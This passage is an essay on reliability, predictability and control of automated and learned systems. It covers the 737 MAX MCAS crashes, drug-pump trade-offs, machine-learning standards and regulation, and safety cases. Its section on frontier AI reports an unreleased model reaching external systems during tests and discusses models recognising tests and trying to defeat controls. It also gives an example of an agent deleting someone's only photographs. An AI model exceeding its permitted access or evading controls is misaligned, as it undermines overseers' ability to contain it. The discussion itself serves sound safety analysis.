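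Effective control therefore requires a predictable response to the intervention and enough warning to cover any delay. It doesn't require predicting everything the machine will do, and slowing the machine down can sometimes remove the need to predict.

### Reliable systems that fail without warning

A reliable system is arguably predictable to someone who knows what it should do, because expecting it to do that will nearly always be right. Pilots surprised by their automation often lacked this knowledge. But even with it, someone who always expects success has no warning of a failure.

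Rare failures are also hard to learn from. Suppose a machine fails three times in a year, and its owner has records of 50 conditions, such as damp weather or a heavy load, each present half the time. Even if none of the conditions is related to the failures, each has a one in eight chance of being present at all three, so about six will look like warning signs. After ten failures, probably none of these false signs would be left.

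Engineers also tend to correct the failures they understand, so the remaining ones may be ones nobody knows how to anticipate. An owner could still reasonably prefer the more reliable machine, especially if its failures do little harm. But its failure rate would be of very little use to someone who has to decide when to stand by with a fire extinguisher.

### Overriding a correct protection

At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically when the reactor lost coolant. This was the correct response, but the operators concluded from an instrument reading that there was too much water and cut the flow. Part of the core melted. The accident would probably have been much less serious if they had been unable to override the pumps.

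Whether an override makes a system safer depends on how often the protection is right and how well the operator can tell when it is wrong. Suppose that a protection acts 1,000 times, 990 times correctly and 10 times wrongly, and that an accident follows whenever the operator overrides a correct action or accepts a wrong one. An operator who overrides 80 per cent of the wrong actions and 2 per cent of the correct ones prevents 8 accidents but causes about 20. To prevent more accidents than they cause, this operator would have to override fewer than 0.8 per cent of the correct actions.

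If the protection were wrong 100 times in 1,000, the same operator would prevent 80 accidents and cause 18. The case for an override is therefore weakest when the protection is very reliable and its mistakes look just like its correct actions, and much stronger when the operator has separate information, such as a view out of the window.

### Conflicts between the requirements

A pilot who flies 800 hours a year with an autopilot that fails once in 100 hours will handle eight failures a year. If the autopilot fails once in 10,000 hours, the pilot will handle one in about twelve years. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice applies here, and the rarity of failures also affects how much attention designers may assume pilots are paying. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international panel's report on the aircraft's certification, traces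 the assumption that pilots react within three seconds to the 1960s, when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. The panel doubted that the assumption still suited more reliable equipment, which pilots may watch less closely.

Weaker supervision doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of better reliability. Suppose that failures become ten times rarer, while the share that the operator misses rises from 5 to 40 per cent. The number of missed failures still falls by a fifth. The change would do net harm only if the operator missed more than half of the failures. If failures instead became a hundred times rarer, the number missed would fall even if the operator caught none of them.

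Predictability can also conflict with adaptation. A fixed program is easier to predict than one that changes, but it copes only with conditions its designers allowed for. Sifakis argues that autonomous systems in changing surroundings need adaptive control, which adjusts their behaviour while they run. He recommends it partly to make up for the absence of human operators, and accepts that designers cannot guarantee some essential properties in advance.

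How serious this conflict is depends on what people want to predict. A heating system that learns how quickly a house loses heat can keep the temperature closer to its target. Residents can then predict the temperature better but may find it harder to predict when the boiler will come on. Designers can also set fixed limits on adaptation, such as a maximum water temperature, but they need to know which limits matter.

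Originality creates a similar difficulty. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that people want AI to produce things they could not produce themselves. A mathematician who could predict a proof word for word would not need to ask for it. Unpredictability does little harm if the mathematician can check the proof before using it, but it is more of a problem when an action takes effect before anyone has checked it. An agent that finds an unexpected way to free disk space may have deleted thousands of duplicate files or the only copies of someone's photographs.

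### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor. They tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes how the original version of MCAS worked. It could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave a reading above a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

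One false reading could therefore cause a series of nose-down commands. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Indonesian investigators also found that MCAS relied too heavily on a single input, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

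The sensors themselves were the same as on the previous model, which helps to explain how the certification process missed the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that the process concentrated on what had changed and what those changes affected. Because the sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, they fell outside that focus, even though they affected MCAS.

A false reading triggered MCAS on three known flights. On the first, a Lion Air crew countered several nose-down commands and then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When the captain reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew completed the flight adjusting the stabiliser by hand. After landing, he told an engineer about a warning light and disagreeing speed and altitude readings.

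The same aircraft took off with a different crew on 29 October 2018. Its left sensor again read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew responded each time but did not fully counter the last few commands. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read about 59 degrees higher than the right shortly after take-off. The crew countered two MCAS commands, the first only partly, and then used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor. The stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before the crash, the motor was apparently reconnected. The pilots made two short corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. *Uncommanded Inputs* (Werfelman, 2023) reports that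 Ethiopian investigators gave "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs as the probable cause.

### What the safety assessment assumed

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not, and classified this hazard as "major" in normal flight. A major hazard should be rare and might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control. Two higher classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", imposed stricter requirements. The NTSB explains that the "major" rating depended on pilots responding promptly and correctly.

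Boeing's pilots tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The tests did not include the sensor failure that might cause this movement, so they left out the failure's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated the assessment in a simulator and kept the same classification.

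The assumed pilot response time was four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser a little over 1 degree in that time, which the assessment treated as manageable. The first automatic movements on the accident flights lasted nine or ten seconds, enough to move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the response times in the FAA's guidance, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

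For less common flight conditions, the assessment rated an MCAS failure as "hazardous" and required a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the probability of being in those conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The panel said that the guidance behind the 1 in 1,000 figure was for choosing flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard industry practice.

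Pilots had little chance to learn about MCAS before the first crash. A draft of their operating manual contained information about it, but the final version did not. The FAA group responsible for assessing pilot training did not fully know how it worked. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered that the flight manual be revised to describe the effects of a false sensor reading and tell pilots to leave the motor disconnected.

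Ethiopian investigators criticised the lack of documentation, but the NTSB called this criticism misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months before the second crash. The Ethiopian crew discussed and used the cutout switches. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review warns that pilots who use these switches before correcting the stabiliser may need considerable force to turn the manual wheel, especially at high speed. Pilots therefore needed to know the order of the actions as well as which switches to use.

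| Requirement | What the design met on paper | What happened in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Failure probabilities met the targets for the assigned hazard classes | One false reading set off repeated nose-down commands |
| Predictability | An engineer could work out the commands from the sensor reading | Crews faced several alerts at once, and the first two had no description of MCAS |
| Controllability | Switches could reverse or disconnect the stabiliser's movement | One crew landed, but two lost control |

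The aircraft was controllable in the sense that suitable actions existed, since the first crew landed it. But if 90 per cent of crews could recover, the chance that two or more out of three would fail is only about 3 per cent. This calculation is rough, because two of the flights involved the same aircraft and we know about the three flights because of the crashes, but it still counts strongly against treating recovery as nearly certain.

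The design was one of several causes. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors. That report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), also examines the replacement of the sensor before the crash and how the previous crew reported their problems. In the Ethiopian case, the NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. Damaged sensors and incomplete reports are common enough that a safety assessment should allow for them.

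After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, it acts only once per false reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Requiring agreement makes false activations much rarer but makes MCAS unavailable more often. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reading falsely high on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that both do falls to 1 in 10 billion, while the chance that a disagreement disables MCAS is about 2 in 100,000. This is a good trade, since Boeing had classified the loss of MCAS as "minor" and allowed it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The trade would be less good if one maintenance mistake affected both sensors, because their failures would no longer be independent.

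### Trading one requirement for another

In its original assessment, Boeing let controllability make up for reliability. It assumed that pilots would correct a false activation, so it could treat such a failure as less serious and accept a higher probability of it. This is reasonable in principle, because a system that fails more often can be safer if people recognise its failures and can easily stop them.

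A hypothetical hospital is choosing between two drug pumps. Pump A fails on one dose in 1,000. An alarm sounds for 98 per cent of its failures, and a nurse responds in time to 95 per cent of those alarms, so staff catch about 93 per cent of its failures in time (0.98 × 0.95). Pump B fails on one dose in 10,000 but has no alarm, and nurses notice only 10 per cent of its failures in time.

| Per 100,000 doses | Pump A | Pump B |
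|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Failures that staff stop in time | 93.1 | 1 |
| Failures that harm a patient | 6.9 | 9 |

If every harmful failure is equally bad, pump A does less harm even though it fails ten times as often. Its advantage depends on both the alarm and the nurse.

The comparison leaves out false alarms. If pump A's alarm also sounded wrongly during 1 per cent of doses, there would be about ten false alarms for every real one, and nurses might begin to ignore the alarm. If they responded in time to 90 per cent of real alarms instead of 95, pump A would harm 11.8 patients and pump B would be the better choice. Each false alarm also takes up a nurse's time and delays a dose, and the delay may do harm.

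Severity matters too, because pump A loses its advantage if its harmful failures are, on average, more than 1.3 times as severe as pump B's. The calculation also treats failures as separate events, but a power supply fault might stop twenty pumps at once when only two nurses are on duty. And an average would not show if nearly all the harm fell on patients treated at night.

Finally, the hospital has to check whether the figures are right. Pump A is safer only if staff stop at least 91 per cent of its failures. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the hospital could plant 32 failures, and staff would have to stop all of them. If the hospital switched off all the other patients' alarms during the test, it would repeat the weakness of Boeing's simulator tests.

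## How standards and laws redefine the terms for machine learning

Pedestrians depend on standards and laws to limit how often the cameras in passing cars fail, because they cannot set that limit themselves, as a hospital can for its drug pumps. Most existing rules were written for systems whose intended behavior somebody had set down in a circuit diagram or a program. Committees and regulators are now adapting these rules to systems that learn from examples.

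The new rules differ greatly in how binding they are. A law binds everyone it covers, while a standard usually binds a company only if a law or contract cites it. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or breach it.

### Quality terms in ISO/IEC 25059

ISO and IEC publish a list of qualities for ordinary software, ISO/IEC 25010. In 2023 they extended it to AI systems in ISO/IEC 25059. A buyer can use the list to check that a contract leaves nothing out, but it doesn't set minimum levels for any of the qualities.

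Reliability keeps most of its classical meaning. arc42 defines it as the degree to which a system performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period, which leaves out only the classical definition's reference to probability. The AI standard adds robustness under reliability, defining it as the degree to which a system maintains its functional correctness "under any circumstances", including unfamiliar and malicious inputs. No system could fully achieve this, so the buyer has to say which circumstances matter. The ISO/IEC (2022) draft referred to the system's "level of performance" instead of its correctness. A door camera that stays accurate in the dark but takes five seconds longer to respond is arguably robust under the published wording but not under the draft.

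Because the standard allows for a certain error rate in machine learning, it also calls for careful measurement of correct and incorrect results.

The terms *user controllability* and *intervenability* both describe control over a system. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time, and the standard treats it as part of usability. Intervenability is the operator's ability to step in before harm occurs, and arc42 lists it under security. For example, a customer who can stop a chatbot's long answer has user controllability, while intervenability would let the company's technician cut the chatbot off from customer accounts during an attack. Both definitions require timely intervention, but neither sets a specific time limit.

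Predictability isn't on the list, so a buyer who used it as a checklist might never think to ask for it.

Voting on the draft second edition closed in March 2026, and European publication is planned for July 2027, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*. The draft keeps these definitions and adds terms such as "control point", which also appears in ISO/IEC TS 8200. It also contains a misplaced note about social sustainability under the definition of "control". ISO is also revising the companion guide for measuring the listed qualities.

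### Functional safety and road vehicles

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, offers little help with developing learned models. Its tables of software techniques list artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults, and advise against it from SIL 2 upwards.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, describes how engineers might combine AI with functional safety. It distinguishes between AI to which existing safety standards apply, AI that also needs other methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also considers what the AI does in the system. For example, a learned model might guide a robot arm while an ordinary light curtain cuts the power when somebody steps too close. Engineers can assess the light curtain under existing standards and need to claim much less for the model. The report's successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series,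 was still under development in July 2026, according to the Luxembourg government's list of standards (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026).

ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. But a detector can work as its developers intended and still fail to recognize a person. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

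ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers list known dangerous situations, change the design or restrict its use, and test the result. They also search for ones that nobody has listed, for instance by driving many miles or varying conditions in a simulator. The manufacturer must set and justify a criterion for acceptable risk.

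ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both car standards to components that use AI. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, and they specify, check and maintain datasets as carefully as other engineering products. They then argue, with evidence, that the component is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

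### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term *learning assurance* for evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work on new data. In its 2024 concept paper, the agency asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that the data represent those conditions, and keep the final test data separate from the training data. Developers verify the model after training and again once it runs on the aircraft's hardware, because converting it for that hardware may change its outputs. The guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, not those that keep learning in flight.

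One objective asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model might do on new data than in tests. The simplest limit of this kind is Hoeffding's inequality. If a fixed model has an error rate of ê on n independent test examples, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

ê + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Suppose a model that detects runways gets 0.5 per cent of 10,000 test pictures wrong. At 95 per cent confidence, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.7 per cent. Cutting the margin to 0.01 percentage points would take about 150 million pictures. Other formulas need fewer pictures when errors are very rare, but they too are valid only if the test pictures resemble what the aircraft will encounter.

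The concept paper is guidance, not law. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

### The NIST framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, uses the classical definition of reliability. Under the framework, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, document where the evidence for this may not apply, and have a way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use.

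The framework is voluntary, however, and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A company could follow it closely and still deploy a system that fails once in ten uses, if it had judged that failure rate acceptable. The definition of reliability is as demanding as it was for a radar set, but nothing obliges a developer to reach a particular level of reliability.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

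Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Systems must also cope with errors and faults, for example by having a backup, and resist attacks such as poisoned training data or manipulated inputs. The article does not specify what level is appropriate, and it sets no separate requirement for predictability.

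Technical standards are meant to supply that detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the areas for which the Commission has requested standards. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a provider who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities start by assuming the provider has met the corresponding legal requirements.

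Accuracy and robustness are the areas closest to reliability, and their standards are among the least advanced. DIN's German project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on accuracy, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. An earlier project that combined the two began in May 2025, according to DIN. The accuracy standard will not be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is therefore unlikely to set a maximum error rate for, say, software that ranks job applicants, and may instead set out how providers should choose and justify one.

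The standard on quality management, EN 18286, is finished. Digital Policy Alert describes it as a harmonised standard in force since 14 October 2026, although CEN's *EN 18286* marked it as not harmonised when members approved it in June. Either way, it covers how a provider organises its work and sets no required level of accuracy for the resulting system.

Delays to the standards contributed to a delay in the law. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft have separate legislation, to which lawmakers are supposed to add the Act's requirements.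 The amendment put machinery under a similar arrangement, and the Commission has to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

None of these rules sets its own maximum failure rate for a learned component:

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Published; second edition in preparation | The buyer or developer |
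| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published as guidance; successor in preparation | Engineers, using other safety standards |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Published; voluntary unless cited | The manufacturer, with a justification |
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance; formal specifications proposed | The applicant and EASA, under existing aircraft rules |
| NIST framework | Published; voluntary | The organisation using it |
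| Article 15 | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider at first, subject to the authorities |

### Evidence for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car uses a camera and a trained model to detect pedestrians when it drives on lit city streets at up to 50 kilometres per hour. If the model detects somebody in the car's path, the car brakes.

A conventional software standard would call for written requirements, code that engineers can trace to them, and tests that exercise the code. The developer can provide all this for the program that runs the model, because that program only has to multiply and add numbers correctly. But such documents and tests are weak evidence that the car will detect pedestrians. The model's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, and no engineer can say which requirement any of them implements. Tests that exercise the code add little,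 because the program carries out nearly the same steps for every picture. It might execute almost every line while processing a single photograph of an empty street.

The newer rules keep the conventional checks for the program and accept other evidence for the model:

| Conventional software | Learned detector |
|---|---|
| Exact requirements for each function | Required detection rates for stated distances, lighting, weather and kinds of people |
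| Code traced to each requirement | Records of how developers chose, labelled and checked the training pictures |
| Tests that exercise each part of the code | Separate test pictures that cover the stated conditions, plus staged dangerous situations |
| Correction of known faults | A limit on remaining errors, and other defences such as radar |
| Control of changes after release | The same, plus monitoring for situations missing from the data |

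A developer has to count missed people as well as missed pictures, because the share of missed pictures does not show how the misses are spread across people. Suppose the camera takes 60 pictures of each person as the car approaches, and the model misses the person in 5 per cent of all pictures. It might miss three scattered pictures of everyone, which would hardly matter. Or it might miss all 60 pictures of one person in 20, perhaps because of a dark coat, and the car would never brake for that person.

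Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the model misses at most one person in 10,000. The zero-failure formula requires about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Ten test cars that each met 100 pedestrians a day could complete the test in a month. But if only one encounter in 1,000 involved a child in heavy rain, the test would include about 30 of them. Thirty successes show with 95 per cent confidence only that the model misses fewer than about 10 per cent of such children. Engineers would need to stage more of these encounters, with dummies or in a simulator, and show that the model responds to a dummy or simulated child as it would to a real one.

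In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023), Markus Borg and colleagues built an emergency braking system for a simulator, trained a model to recognise pedestrians and published the complete argument for its safety. One requirement was to recognise 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres, and another limited misses across consecutive images. A separate program rejected camera images that differed too much from the training data. The argument is a useful model of how to present safety evidence, but it covers only a very restricted set of simulated conditions, so it does not justify trusting the detector on a city street.

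### Safety cases

An argument like Borg's is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that a pedestrian detector is acceptably safe on lit streets at up to 50 kilometres per hour. It then divides this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The smaller claims might be that the model misses at most one person in 10,000, that the test streets resemble those where people will drive, that the brakes respond in time, and that the system switches off outside its stated conditions. A reader can then challenge one claim without rejecting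 the whole document.

Setting out the claims also shows how doubts add up. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims, and the doubts are independent, the assessor should be about 81 per cent sure that all four are true (0.95^4). This falls to 80 per cent if no two claims can be false together, and rises to 95 per cent if the claims are either all true or all false. Extensive documentation does not remove this problem, and an argument with a wrong assumption can look as orderly as a good one.

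Critics of safety cases can point to the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. The work had started from a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the contractor had left more than 40 per cent of the identified hazards open. Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones that concentrated on the main risks.

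In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson objects more generally that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants them to look for ways it could be unsafe. Supporters of safety cases can meet part of this objection by paying an independent team to look for flaws in the case. That works only if the team has enough time and access, and if somebody can refuse approval when the team finds a serious flaw.

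### OpenAI's proposal

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training continues on frontier models, the most capable ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests. The company was also tightening restrictions on what its research systems could access.

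This use of a safety case differs from Feakins and colleagues' definition, which concerns deploying a system in a given context. Before training continues, developers cannot test the final model because it does not exist yet. They can forecast its training loss quite well but are much worse at forecasting particular abilities. A safety case for training therefore has to rely mainly on the conditions around the model, such as what it can access, how quickly staff would notice a problem, and when they would stop to test again.

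*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer might use. One is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. This is fairly easy to support for a weak model, but much harder for one that has reached its maker's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A developer might instead argue that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm, but evidence from tests is less convincing if the model can recognise them. A third argument is that the developer's controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. Testers can check this by having a model deliberately try to defeat the controls. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that controls need this kind of checking.

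Feakins and colleagues call for rethinking the foundations of frontier safety cases. Leveson's objection also applies here, perhaps more strongly than to oil platforms, because a developer that wants to resume an expensive training run has a large stake in the conclusion. A good safety case could establish that specific controls stopped specific attacks and make clear which assumptions everyone is relying on, but not that testers had thought of every attack. The proposal's value would depend heavily on whether someone outside the company could reject the case.

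### Three kinds of redefinition

When a rule for machine learning redefines an old term, it may measure the same requirement in a new way, change the requirement, or weaken it. One can distinguish these cases by checking whether any system would pass the new rule but fail the old one, and whether any would pass the old rule but fail the new one.

| Accepted only by the new rule | Accepted only by the old rule | Result |
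|---|---|---|
| none | none | New measure, same demand |
| some | some | Changed demand |
| some | none | Weaker demand |
| none | some | Stronger demand |

Suppose a city limits its buses to one breakdown per 1,000 hours, then changes the limit to one per 20,000 kilometres. If every bus averages 20 kilometres per hour, the same buses pass and only the measure has changed. If their speeds differ, the requirement itself has changed. A bus that averages 40 kilometres per hour could break down every 500 hours and still pass, while one that averages 10 would fail if it broke down every 1,000 hours, which the old limit allowed.

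A comparison of rules has to include the evidence that each one accepts. Two rules might both require at most one failure in 10,000 uses, but if one accepts a week of testing as proof and the other accepts the manufacturer's assurance, they will not allow the same systems.

By ordinary standards, a payroll program that gets one salary in 1,000 wrong has a defect, and its maker should correct it. Under the definition of functional correctness in the AI standard, ISO/IEC 25059, the maker of a learned payroll system could present the same result as an expected error rate. A program that always calculates salaries correctly would pass either way, but under the AI standard a program that makes errors could pass too, so a buyer who switches to it weakens the requirement. Payroll has exact rules, so buyers don't need to accept this, and the standard doesn't force them to, since it sets no error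 rate.

The test also shows that the requirement for the pedestrian detector has become weaker, but for a different reason. No camera recognises every pedestrian in every picture, so a rule that treated each miss as a defect would reject every detector, whereas the newer rule accepts some. The test cannot show whether a weaker requirement is justified. For the detector, that depends on the alternatives, such as a driver without one, and on how many misses the buyer allows.

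Article 15 gives a different result, because it is stricter about attacks than the older standard and possibly more lenient about ordinary failures. For example, an operator's old contract might require the system that decides when to shut off a gas main after a leak to meet SIL 2 under IEC 61508, or less than one dangerous failure in 100 demands. A learned system that misses one leak in 50 fails SIL 2, but its provider might persuade the authorities that this accuracy is appropriate under Article 15. Another learned system misses only one ordinary leak in 200, but an attacker can easily alter the sensor readings so that it ignores a leak. It could be within the SIL 2 failure limit, which does not measure resistance to attack, but it should fail Article 15. The future accuracy standard could remove the leniency about ordinary failures by requiring providers to meet existing limits for each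 use.

The 2026 amendment may also change which systems must comply. The European Union now intends "safety component" to include only AI whose purpose, as determined by its provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A provider that sold the leak software solely to improve efficiency might not have to comply with Article 15 at all, although an operator that later relied on it for safety could take on the provider's duties.

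### Adaptation or a lower bar

The best argument for redefinition is that the old evidence would not measure what people want to know, such as how many pedestrians a detector misses. A developer could trace and test every line of the program that runs the detector without learning that number. The new rules require someone to measure a learned model's errors. This is in one respect more demanding than the practice it replaces, because DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software.

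Insisting on the old evidence could also lead to more deaths. Jessica Cicchino (2022) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians and found that the systems were associated with 25 to 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. A rule requiring engineers to explain every number in a trained model would probably have kept many of these systems off the road.

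But Cicchino found no evidence that these systems helped on dark roads without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more, or while the car was turning. The systems were also assisting a driver, and a detector that misses half of all pedestrians can be a worthwhile backup for someone who is watching the road but would be a terrible replacement. Her results are therefore a good reason to allow imperfect detectors for a stated purpose in stated conditions, but not to call a detector reliable without mentioning the purpose or conditions.

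Critics of redefinition can argue that rules are adjusting to whatever the technology can deliver. If a committee accepts an error rate because machine learning usually has one, and lets the developer choose the rate, very few systems will fail to meet the standard. Buyers may still assume that the word "reliable" offers the protection it did on a relay's data sheet. Recent changes to the European standards process add to this suspicion. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), delayed AI standards may skip the final vote if a public enquiry goes well, with any comments held over for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that speeding up the work could undermine consensus.

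Some of this criticism goes too far. A faster procedure can still produce a strict standard, and postponing a requirement does not change it, though people go without its protection in the meantime. The older requirements were also less strict than their reputation suggests. IEC 61508 allows software to reach the highest safety integrity level without a measured failure rate, and a car malfunction can count as "normally controllable" even if one driver in ten cannot handle it.

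The critics have a stronger case about pass marks. A better measure does not protect anyone until somebody decides what result is good enough, and most of the new rules leave that decision to the developer, the buyer or a standard that does not yet exist. According to Downer, engineers could accept indirect evidence about a new airliner partly because similar ones had a long safety record. Most learned systems have no comparable record, so leaving their pass marks open is riskier.

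Regulators could make the dispute easier to settle by publishing the old requirement next to the new one. For the gas main, they might state that the limit remains one missed leak in 100 and that the provider must now demonstrate this on separate test data. The European Union says its amendment does not reduce the protection that the AI Act aims to provide. It also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product laws already offer equivalent protection. Protection may be maintained in both cases, but nobody can check equivalence for a particular system without knowing how many failures each set of rules would allow.
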